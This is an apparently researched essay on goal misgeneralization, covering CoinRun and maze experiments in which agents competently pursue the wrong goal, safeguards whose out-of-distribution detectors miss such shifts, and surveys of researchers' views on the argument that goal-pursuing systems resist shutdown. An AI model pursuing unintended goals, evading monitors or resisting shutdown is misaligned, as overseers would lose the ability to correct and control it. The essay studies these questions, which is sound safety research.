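Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the usual positive correlation between networks' accuracy on in-distribution data and their accuracy on shifted data. On Colored MNIST, the correlation was positive with few wrong labels and negative with many. On satellite images, it stayed positive if training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

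These exceptions make accuracy on familiar data a less reliable predictor of accuracy on shifted data, but they alone are not evidence that the results are noise. A negative correlation is still a regular pattern, and accuracy may vary with something else. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data from several sources whose mix of labels changes. Accuracy on the worst-performing group varied with the size of the shift (R² between 0.86 and 0.97), but not with that group's accuracy on familiar data.

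Language models show a similar regularity. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved stages of training). A model's loss on general text predicted its loss on other tasks through a power law, and the curve depended mainly on the training data. Replacing the usual transformer architecture with a very different one, Mamba, barely changed the curve. The law also held on a set of science questions where a Mamba model's accuracy never rose above chance, so the underlying probabilities can change in an orderly way while accuracy stays at chance.

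### Shortcuts

A network can also score at chance while following a fixed rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer indicated the shape. It had learned where stars appear instead of what they look like, and a rule based on position is right half the time if position and shape are unrelated.

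Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut because it works on i.i.d. test data but fails out of distribution. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the stars from the moons in training, and the network's inductive bias determined which one it used. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut.

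Practical systems also learn shortcuts. One classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and made its predictions using the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Other networks label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, or label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. These networks extend what they learned far beyond their training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe their fault as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", which would also describe the robot that takes every parcel to the far wall.

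### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks from the same training process often take different shortcuts. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 grows at 0.25 a day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 10. In the standard model, 15% of the population is infected at the peak if people are infectious for 4 days, and 36% if they are infectious for 10. The forecast therefore depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

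"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020) reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classification network, that were trained identically except for the random seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies had nearly equal accuracy, but any two of them gave different labels to 51% of the images on average. On ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on about 25%.

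The differences between copies could be systematic. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only a random starting point. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on images from the four camera types in their training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type. In a language task, models had similar test scores, but the correlation between their judgments about occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

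The differences among the 50 copies are compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues' plots compare weak models with strong ones, whereas the 50 copies had almost the same accuracy on familiar data and would fall at nearly the same point on the horizontal axis. Models at that point can still differ in accuracy on shifted data when a line describes the overall trend.

### Equal loss in language models

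More data would show which of the two epidemic forecasts is right, since they soon diverge. But Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argued in *Position* (2024) that even unlimited data from the training distribution would leave some of a language model's behaviour undetermined, because prompts with probability zero under that distribution do not affect the loss.

Researchers trained a small transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the order rule, but a model can still make the numbers match by adding two b's. The trained transformer made them match for 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 runs, compared with 0% before training.

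Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with extra examples for these prompts, helpful for one model and misleading for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they made the numbers match, so the researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. That rate is far above the starting value of zero, but it doesn't show whether the remaining completions followed some other rule or none.

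Prompts that are merely very rare raise a similar problem. For a simplified class of training distributions, Reizinger and colleagues proved that a model can match the distribution almost perfectly and still be unable to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

### Order without a goal

These measurements show that noise is a poor general description of how networks behave on shifted data. They are much weaker evidence that the delivery robot would head for the far wall. Suppose a network steers the robot and reverts to a constant output in unfamiliar buildings. If left turns were slightly more common than right turns in training, that output might be a gentle left turn, and the robot would circle beside the lifts. This behaviour would be entirely predictable, but it would also be the failure that the doubters expect.

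Kang and colleagues came closest to testing a policy with a system that could label an image or abstain. It earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. The network predicted the reward for each option, and the system chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten classes, the average reward for each label is −3.5, so the system abstained more often as the images became noisier and the predictions approached the average rewards. An ordinary classifier, which had not been trained to predict a reward for abstaining, kept choosing labels.

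A drift towards average rewards is enough to explain what the abstaining system did, though an observer might credit it with a goal of avoiding mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's canon, a rule from animal psychology, and recommend against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut can explain its performance. It seems right to apply the same rule before crediting a network with a goal.

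A classifier gives one answer per image, and that answer does not affect the next image. Evidence of a goal can come only from a system that acts repeatedly and must respond to the results of its earlier actions. An example would be a robot that takes a new route around each obstacle and still ends up at the same wall. Kang and colleagues left such multistep problems to future work.

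## 2018 to 2022: agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

A robot that takes a wrong turn has to choose its next action based on what it sees in a different corridor. In 2010, researchers in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, worked out how much harm this can do. If any theorem gives reason to expect an agent to stop acting competently once it leaves its training data, theirs is a good candidate.

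### How one mistake can lead to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that engineers usually treated imitation as ordinary supervised learning on i.i.d. data, although a learner's actions influence its own later inputs. Suppose a person steers the delivery robot through many buildings, and an engineer trains a policy to predict the person's action from the camera image. This method is known as behaviour cloning. Let T be the number of steps in a delivery, and let ε be the rate at which the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 and 1. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the bound is

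cost of the cloned policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

Until the policy first departs from the expert's choice, it meets the same situations as the expert, so the error rate ε still applies. By the union bound, the probability of a departure somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. After that, it may face situations the expert never faced, and ε gives no information about its error rate there. The proof therefore assumes the maximum cost of 1 for each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

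With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a departure is at most 10% and the extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake cost 1 and had no further consequences, the extra cost would be only 0.1. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound on the extra cost.

The bound is tight. Suppose the policy errs only on the first step, with probability 10%, and the error leaves the robot behind a locked door for the rest of the run. Its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.1%, and its expected extra cost is exactly 10. After the error, though, the robot waits behind the door rather than behaving randomly.

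Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 result by Kääriäinen on predicting sequences, where the same T and ε lead to about 4.7 expected mistakes. A very simple learner produces this number. There are two possible outputs, the correct one never changes, and the learner copies its own previous output except for a slip once in a thousand steps. Its errors compound because it copies a wrong output as reliably as a correct one, until another slip corrects it.

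So the proof uses the maximum cost because information about the learner is missing. Like the bounds of domain adaptation theory, this bound does not distinguish between a robot that circles and one that drives to the far wall.

### DAgger and a revised bound

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer trains a policy on the expert's runs. The robot then drives under that policy while the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The engineer adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

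The benefit depends on whether the task allows recovery from mistakes. Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If a wrong action adds at most five steps, the bound is 0.5 for the figures above. If a wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10.

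DAgger widens the training distribution to include the learner's own mistakes. If every training building had its desk at the end of the corridor, DAgger would not help the robot in a building where the desk is halfway along.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning is often better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Suppose that the expert never acts randomly, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and its size does not grow with T, as when one set of weights serves every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

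8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of demonstrations. With up to one unit of reward per step, R equals T, so the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. For a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations, T = 100 and δ = 0.05, it is 1.4.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The policy's run and the expert's run are the same up to the first disagreement, so the chance of any disagreement doesn't depend on which of them chooses the actions. The distribution shift therefore adds no error at this point in the proof. Quadratic growth can still occur if the engineer trains a separate rule for each step, or if the expert acts partly at random. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the policy's shortfall, as a share of the possible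 reward, did not grow with run length.

Even this proof allows for the policy losing all reward after a single disagreement with the expert. The improvement comes from a better estimate of how often the policy departs from the expert, and the theory still doesn't describe what the policy does after departing.

### LeCun's argument about language models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a related argument about language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using their earlier output as input. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides give the probability that an n-token answer is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, "assuming independence of errors", where e is the chance that each token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer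 about once in 23,000.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, and a model that is off track has a 10% chance of returning. As the text gets longer, the probability that the model is on track levels off at about 91%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that modern models write several pages of coherent text and routinely correct themselves partway through, which is hard to reconcile with a uniform error rate.

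One participant in the forum discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* stated the more general premise that one shouldn't expect a fitted function to be correct in a region of the input space where it had no examples of correct outputs. Another participant welcomed this description but denied that text outside the distribution must therefore stop being coherent and true. The first comment is the kind of reasoning one would expect if the i.i.d. assumption shapes people's expectations, but it is only one comment, and it concerns whether outputs are correct, not whether they are random.

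### Christiano's argument and the conjecture

In 2018, Christiano asked which parts of a model could produce a harmful failure. He called a failure benign if the system doesn't know how to handle a new situation and performs poorly, perhaps erratically, though such a failure can still be disastrous when the stakes are high. He called a failure malign if the system stays competent but uses its intelligence for an unintended goal. A malign failure requires intelligence, and only the parts of a model that are used during training can be intelligent, so the failure must come from those parts behaving badly under new conditions.

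Christiano saw this as a reason for hope, because researchers who look inside a model might find the relevant mechanism by observing it on ordinary training data, without having to guess which strange input would trigger the failure.

Christiano's claim was that the intelligent parts of a model must do something in training, which leaves open what they do elsewhere. One early commenter took the argument to mean that a model cannot behave intelligently outside its training distribution, but Christiano answered that he was not assuming this.

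The forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposes the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture" about agents trained with an aligned loss function, meaning one that rewards what the engineer wants. The conjecture is that if such an agent is too far out of distribution to be aligned, it will not act intelligently either. The post asks for counterexamples, such as an agent that fights for one army, then defects to another when its surroundings change but keeps its fighting skills.

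Christiano rejected the conjecture ("I definitely don't believe this!"). He replied that machinery that worked in training need not aim at the same goal out of distribution, or at any goal related to the loss. He added that a loss that reliably ranks policies by how well they behave does not guarantee an aligned agent.

Another reply suggests how a model could stay capable while pursuing the wrong goal. A trained model relies on various regularities in its surroundings, and those that keep it aligned may fail sooner than those that keep it capable. If someone moves the desk, for example, the robot can still drive but may deliver to the wrong place.

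### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues tested this with video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few, and then tested it with the coin in a random reachable place.

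The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Three other experiments gave similar results.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze I | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
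| Maze II | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. Each key opened one chest, and the test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still predictably pursued keys, but it sometimes did so incompetently, spending the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

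The results held across several random seeds. Researchers had seen image classifiers learn different shortcuts when only the seed changed, but in these games the inductive bias apparently favoured one rule strongly enough that the seed made little difference.

The coin apparently had some influence on Langosco and colleagues' agent, but not much. The agent missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent would if it couldn't see the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, the coin apparently had hardly any influence, since making it invisible left the agent's reward almost unchanged.

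When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In Maze I, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

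### Defining the failure

To call CoinRun a case of goal misgeneralization, one needs a way to tell a misdirected agent from a broken one. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is a record of what the agent did. In one, the agent was pursuing some reward function R. In the other, it was a device d, a fixed rule for acting that was not optimized for any goal. Each possible R and d has a prior weight η, and the probability of the trajectory under each explanation is a weighted average:

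p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R), summed over the possible reward functions;

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d), summed over the possible devices.

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories there have, on average, a higher p_agt(τ) than p_dev(τ). If the delivery robot starts from many rooms and always ends up at the far wall, its routes are likely under the goal "reach the far wall" and unlikely under a rule picked without regard to any goal.

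The researchers tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using a program to generate two sets of paths. Paths in the first set took the shortest route to where the goal used to be. Those in the second wandered at random for 50 steps unless they came across the familiar route. Treating both explanations as equally likely beforehand, the researchers calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the first set came from a goal-directed agent, and about 0.07 for the second. The definition therefore separates the two failures in a simple case, but the paths did not come from a trained network. For larger environments, the calculation soon becomes intractable, and it is hard to choose sensible prior weights for the possible goals.

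Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. An agent that could not reach a relocated coin even after a little tuning would not meet this definition.

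Both definitions are about behaviour and do not require the network to contain a representation of its goal, so a doubter who denies that such a representation exists can still accept that goal misgeneralization occurs.

### One agent, two kinds of failure

In the most useful experiment for this dispute, Shah and colleagues tested a single agent under two different distribution shifts. Other researchers had built the agent to study learning by imitation. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner.

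In the first test, the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the partner past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though its inputs included its own past rewards. It did far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1. In the second test, Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

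These results make sense if an agent's skills and aims depend on different regularities in its training data. Turning the view upside down changes every image the network receives, so the agent can no longer navigate. Replacing a helpful partner with a misleading one that looks the same changes only whether following it earns reward, so the agent can still follow it. The doubters expected agents not to pursue goals outside their training data, which was right for the first shift and wrong for the second.

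An agent can also cause such a shift by doing well, not only by making mistakes as in the theory of imitation. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned rewards for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, so shields were valuable. When the agent ran for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

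Shah and colleagues also report that Gopher, a language model, asked users needless questions about sums that contained no unknowns. But they designed many of their examples to show the effect, and they acknowledge that such examples give little information about how likely it is in practice.

### Detectors that miss the shift

One participant replied to the conjecture by proposing a safeguard that shuts a machine down whenever its observations don't resemble its training data. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training inputs, could measure the resemblance, since it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. For example, a factory robot that opened an emergency exit and saw open sky would be shut down. Another participant objected that a new machine on the factory floor might look ordinary enough to pass the check but still require the robot to behave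 differently.

Results on CoinRun and the maze support this objection. In work first presented in 2024, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues wanted an agent to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor for help. Sophisticated methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs failed to identify the shift. A crude rule that had the agent ask for help after spending a while on a level without solving it worked better.

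The likely reason is that nearly everything in a test level also appears in the training levels. The coin's new position matters because of how it relates to the reward, which a detector of strange images doesn't measure. The crude rule can work because an agent that runs past the coin doesn't finish the level, but the rule takes effect only after the agent has gone the wrong way. That delay is harmless in a video game, but the delivery robot might already have opened the fire door.

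The CoinRun agent is a counterexample to the conjecture because it had an aligned loss function, yet when the coin moved, it stopped pursuing the coin and kept its skills. The conjecture applies even though the shift was small, since it treats any situation where the agent is no longer aligned as too far out of distribution, however familiar the situation looks.

The size of the shift limits what one can infer about stranger situations. The clearest cases of goal misgeneralization come from shifts that separate the intended goal from the learned one while leaving the agent's surroundings familiar. A halfway desk is such a shift, but a flooded or burning building might also disrupt the robot's skills.

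### Are these only toy agents?

Another reply to the conjecture accepted these experiments as evidence, but noted that they used toy environments and that the network may have found the wrong algorithm. A rule like "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" would explain much of what the CoinRun agent did. The network had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so it could not have been carrying out a plan stored earlier.

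Langosco and colleagues found more support for this view by examining how the agent was trained. Their method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. If the actor had been aiming for the place the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept going right in all 114 cases, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach that place. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network learns to run its own optimization process.

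The maze agent's behaviour is harder to explain as a reflex. The researchers generated the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two points. To reach the top right corner, an agent often has to move away from it first, and one that only headed up and to the right would get stuck in a dead end. An agent that reaches the same corner through many unfamiliar mazes is close to the robot that finds a new way around each obstacle and still ends up at the same wall. This is reasonable evidence that its behaviour is organized around an end point, but it doesn't show how the network represents that end point or whether it plans.

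The simplicity of the cue also doesn't rebut the argument for risk. "Go to the end of the corridor" is a simple cue too, and a robot that follows it takes the parcel to the wrong place however it encodes the cue. A better objection is that more varied training would remove such cues, as randomly placing the coins did. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had fixed it themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay constant throughout any training process, and that engineers would have to anticipate which of them will matter.

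The game results therefore refute two of the claims that "arbitrary" can stand for, if they are meant as general rules about behaviour out of distribution. Claim 3, that the behaviour is random, fails because the agents repeatedly went to the same wrong places, even after training from different random starting points. Claim 4, that the behaviour is incompetent, fails because getting through a new level or maze takes skill. Each claim can still be true in a particular case. For example, the agent with the upside-down view was incompetent, but it was hardly acting at random, since it stayed stuck in one spot.

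The game experiments can't be used to estimate how often agents competently pursue the wrong goal, because the researchers usually chose a shift that they expected to separate two goals. Estimating that rate would require varying many fixed features of training, without knowing beforehand which of them the agent relies on, and counting how often it competently pursues something else. Shah and colleagues called for a study of this kind in 2022.

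## 2022 to 2025: what machine learning researchers said

The games show how some agents behave, but not why so many researchers doubted that agents would behave that way. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI and its risks. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them were randomly selected from researchers who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations.

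Gates asked what they thought of the argument that very capable AI systems will not pursue quite the aims their designers had in mind, and that the mismatch is a danger. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 people said both. The common reasons for rejecting it were:

- developers will solve such problems in the normal course of their work (a category that mixed quite different answers);
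- humans have alignment problems too;
- people will test the systems and fix any faults before release;
- designers will not choose an objective that leads to danger;
- alignment does not have to be perfect.

None of these is the claim that a system would produce only noise outside its training distribution. That is only weak evidence against the i.i.d. explanation, because the question gave people little reason to make the claim. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and the difficulty was expressing these wishes mathematically. The delivery robot has a different problem, which is that it could learn the wrong goal even though its reward was correct in every training building. The question didn't raise that problem, so interviewees who thought it impossible didn't have to say so.

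A second question was closer to the topic, since it concerned the argument that a system already pursuing a goal has an incentive to avoid being shut down. Of 91 people who responded, 55 called that argument valid at some point. Those who rejected it mostly said that nobody would design the loss function that way, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. Again, the i.i.d. argument was not among the most common replies.

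### Doubt by field

If the doubt came from learning theory, the people who know the theory best should doubt the most. Gates's project sorted the interviewees into fields twice, once by how they described their work and once by their Google Scholar pages and websites. The table gives the share of each group who never called the alignment argument valid. Among all 95 interviewees, the share was 42%.

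| Field | Sorted by interview | Sorted by online profile |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 62% | 57% |
| Language processing | 57% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 55% | 35% |
| Mathematics or theory | 44% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31% | 30% |
| Near-term safety | 17% | 18% |
| Inference | (no such group) | 12% |

The theorists look sceptical in the second column but about average in the first. Each of their groups had about 16 members, so the difference between 44% and 56% is about two people. Even 56% is only slightly more than one standard error above the overall figure.

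Vision and language researchers were more sceptical than average in both columns, but there is no obvious reason to think they know more learning theory than the others. Vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. The "inference" group, presumably people who work on statistical inference, should know the i.i.d. assumption well, but it had the fewest sceptics. Unusually many of its members had heard of AI alignment. The low figure for reinforcement learning would fit the i.i.d. explanation, because researchers in that field can't easily forget that a policy's actions change its data. But they too were more likely to have heard of alignment. Familiarity with AI safety and alignment fits these differences at least as well as training in learning theory does.

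The project's own account of its methods describes several weaknesses. Gates did not ask everyone every question, and sometimes skipped one because the interviewee seemed uninterested. This matters little for the alignment question, which nearly everyone answered. Someone other than the interviewer did most of the tagging, which the account describes as "somewhat haphazard". The taggers could see who had said what, and nobody systematically checked their work. A remark about distribution shift could easily have ended up under a broad tag, such as the one for problems that developers will solve anyway.

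Many of the answers were probably also improvised. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and Gates wrote in a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most people in the conference sample had not thought much about the world 50 years ahead. When Gates wrote to the interviewees about five months later, 42 of the 82 who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People whose doubts rested on a theory they had learned as students would probably have held firmer views, though the question did not cover which way their beliefs had moved.

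### Remarks about unfamiliar situations

Some researchers did talk about how systems behave outside their training data. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of 83 transcripts that interviewees agreed to share, a computational neuroscientist said that current tools "break down in very obvious places" when people push them beyond the setting they are used in. The neuroscientist also worried about adversarial images, which suggest that networks "are not really doing what we think they're doing". These remarks are close to the doubters' premise, but the neuroscientist used them to argue that general AI was at least 50 years away. Asked about the alignment argument, the neuroscientist answered, "Oh, I completely agree", because no company or society could settle on a clear objective for such a system.

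The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also connected generalization with the speed of progress. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked him whether skills learned from games and code might transfer to work where training data are hard to collect. He replied that these were "exactly the kinds of things we should watch for". He treated success outside the training domain as an open question for experiments, rather than assuming that systems would produce only noise there.

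Researchers with a grounding in probability theory can also worry about AI. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) records a machine learning professor who counted a probability textbook among the main influences on his work and feared "some runaway event of more powerful machines". He is not typical, since he also called himself a hanger-on of the AI safety world. The textbook also takes a Bayesian approach, which differs from the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

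### Field's survey

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts on their beliefs and knowledge. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. The sample is not representative of the field, because some of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field attended.

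Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. To write them, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then reworded the nine most prominent. None of them concerns generalization or distribution shift. So the i.i.d. argument was also not among the main objections in this second reading of some of the same interviews, although the reading was limited by the questions Gates had asked.

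The statement closest to the dispute is "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 37% agreed with it. They also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this cluster the view of AI as a controllable tool. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of the people who expected AIs to have no goals of their own must have agreed with that too.

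Field attributes the scepticism to unfamiliarity. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard of it. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to believe that one can always turn an AI off (a correlation of −0.30) or that future AIs will be tools without goals (−0.19). Both correlations are weak. The stronger one accounts for 9% of the variation in answers, and it could arise because people who are already worried read more about AI safety. Field also gave each respondent one of four short articles, chosen at random, and opinions barely changed. An article takes five minutes to read, so this is poor evidence that longer study would have no effect.

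His figures on technical knowledge are more directly relevant to the i.i.d. explanation. Among all respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the method at the centre of the theory, compared with 26% of academics. People who barely recognize the name are unlikely to have based their views about AI systems' goals on the theory's theorems. They could still have picked up the habit of assuming i.i.d. data, because anyone who has tested a model on held-out data has relied on that assumption, whether or not they know its name.

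One correlation points the other way. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a family of probability models, were more inclined to agree that AI scientists that outperform humans are too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, about as strong as Field's result on instrumental convergence. But the statement is about timing, and with so many pairs of questions, a few correlations of this size would turn up by chance.

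In the written comments, one respondent said that current language models are "non-agential" and have no objectives. Another objected to a reading because its author "extrapolate[d] naively" from a set of data points, which the respondent said anyone with a scientific brain knows one cannot do. The i.i.d. explanation would predict this distrust of extrapolation, but the respondent was complaining about forecasts of AI progress, not about what a network does with unfamiliar inputs.

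### Reviewers and the research record

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay about the paper by Ngo and colleagues, reports that the reviewers liked the paper but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". If this second-hand account is right, the chair was asking for more evidence. A chair who was confident that networks produce only noise out of distribution could have made the stronger complaint that the paper's central claim was false. ICLR, another large conference, published the paper in 2024 as a position paper.

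Langosco and colleagues presented their demonstration at ICML in 2022, the year after the conference from which Gates drew interviewees. They wrote in the abstract that earlier work had typically studied cases where an agent "fails to do anything sensible at test time". This is fair evidence that breakdown was the familiar kind of failure. Researchers may have studied breakdowns because theory led them to expect nothing else, or because breakdowns are common and easy to notice. The "prevailing belief" that Kang and colleagues described in 2023 was likewise based on observed failures.

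### The same premise as a reason for alarm

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, told the Future of Life Institute (2016) that a speech system could do well on one kind of recording and then perform terribly on accented speech or noisy data. He added that "having systems that fail unpredictably is not a good thing" as they spread into the world. He saw such failures as a reason to work on safety, though they might have reassured a doubter.

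Dietterich similarly argued from the theory in his 2025 talk, warning that errors outside the training distribution could be arbitrarily serious because the theory gives no guarantee there. One of his slides put the acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway at one death in 100 million hours. The theory can't guarantee that level of safety outside the training distribution, and he concluded, "We need a new methodology".

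Part of his proposal is to check what a network f does between neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂. For every α between 0 and 1, an engineer compares

f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) with αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂).

If the largest difference is small, the network's output does not change erratically between the two examples. This test would detect some erratic behaviour, but not the delivery robot's mistake, because blending two buildings that each have the desk at the end of the corridor produces a third building with the desk at the end. Dietterich considered general-purpose AI a harder case than a truck, because nobody has defined the range of conditions in which it is supposed to work and its potential harms are so varied.

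The missing guarantee can therefore alarm people as easily as it reassures them. Dietterich differs from an unworried doubter partly in how much damage he thinks an incompetent system can do. But he did not argue that the errors would serve a goal, so someone could share all his concern about accidents and still dismiss the idea of a robot that competently takes parcels to the wrong place.

### Other explanations for the doubt

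Trust in testing was one of the common reasons given in Gates's interviews. A researcher who took the i.i.d. assumption for granted might read too much into a delivery robot passing its tests in held-out buildings, and be calm because the robot seems certain to work. This is nearly the opposite of expecting noise. The interviews support this version of the i.i.d. explanation best, though they don't show how many of the researchers who mentioned testing were reasoning this way.

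Others expect developers to deal with distribution shift. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope considers a learned optimizer, a network that helps to train other networks. If its developers trained it on one kind of learning signal and then used it with human feedback, it would meet a different distribution. Pope expects that they might have to train it further, and he counts this among "ordinary engineering challenges". The CoinRun results give this view some support, since a little variation in training greatly reduced the problem, but they give it less support in cases where nobody knows which feature to vary.

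A third group doubts that models have goals at all. The objection from the respondent who called language models non-agential doesn't depend on the i.i.d. assumption, since it would apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

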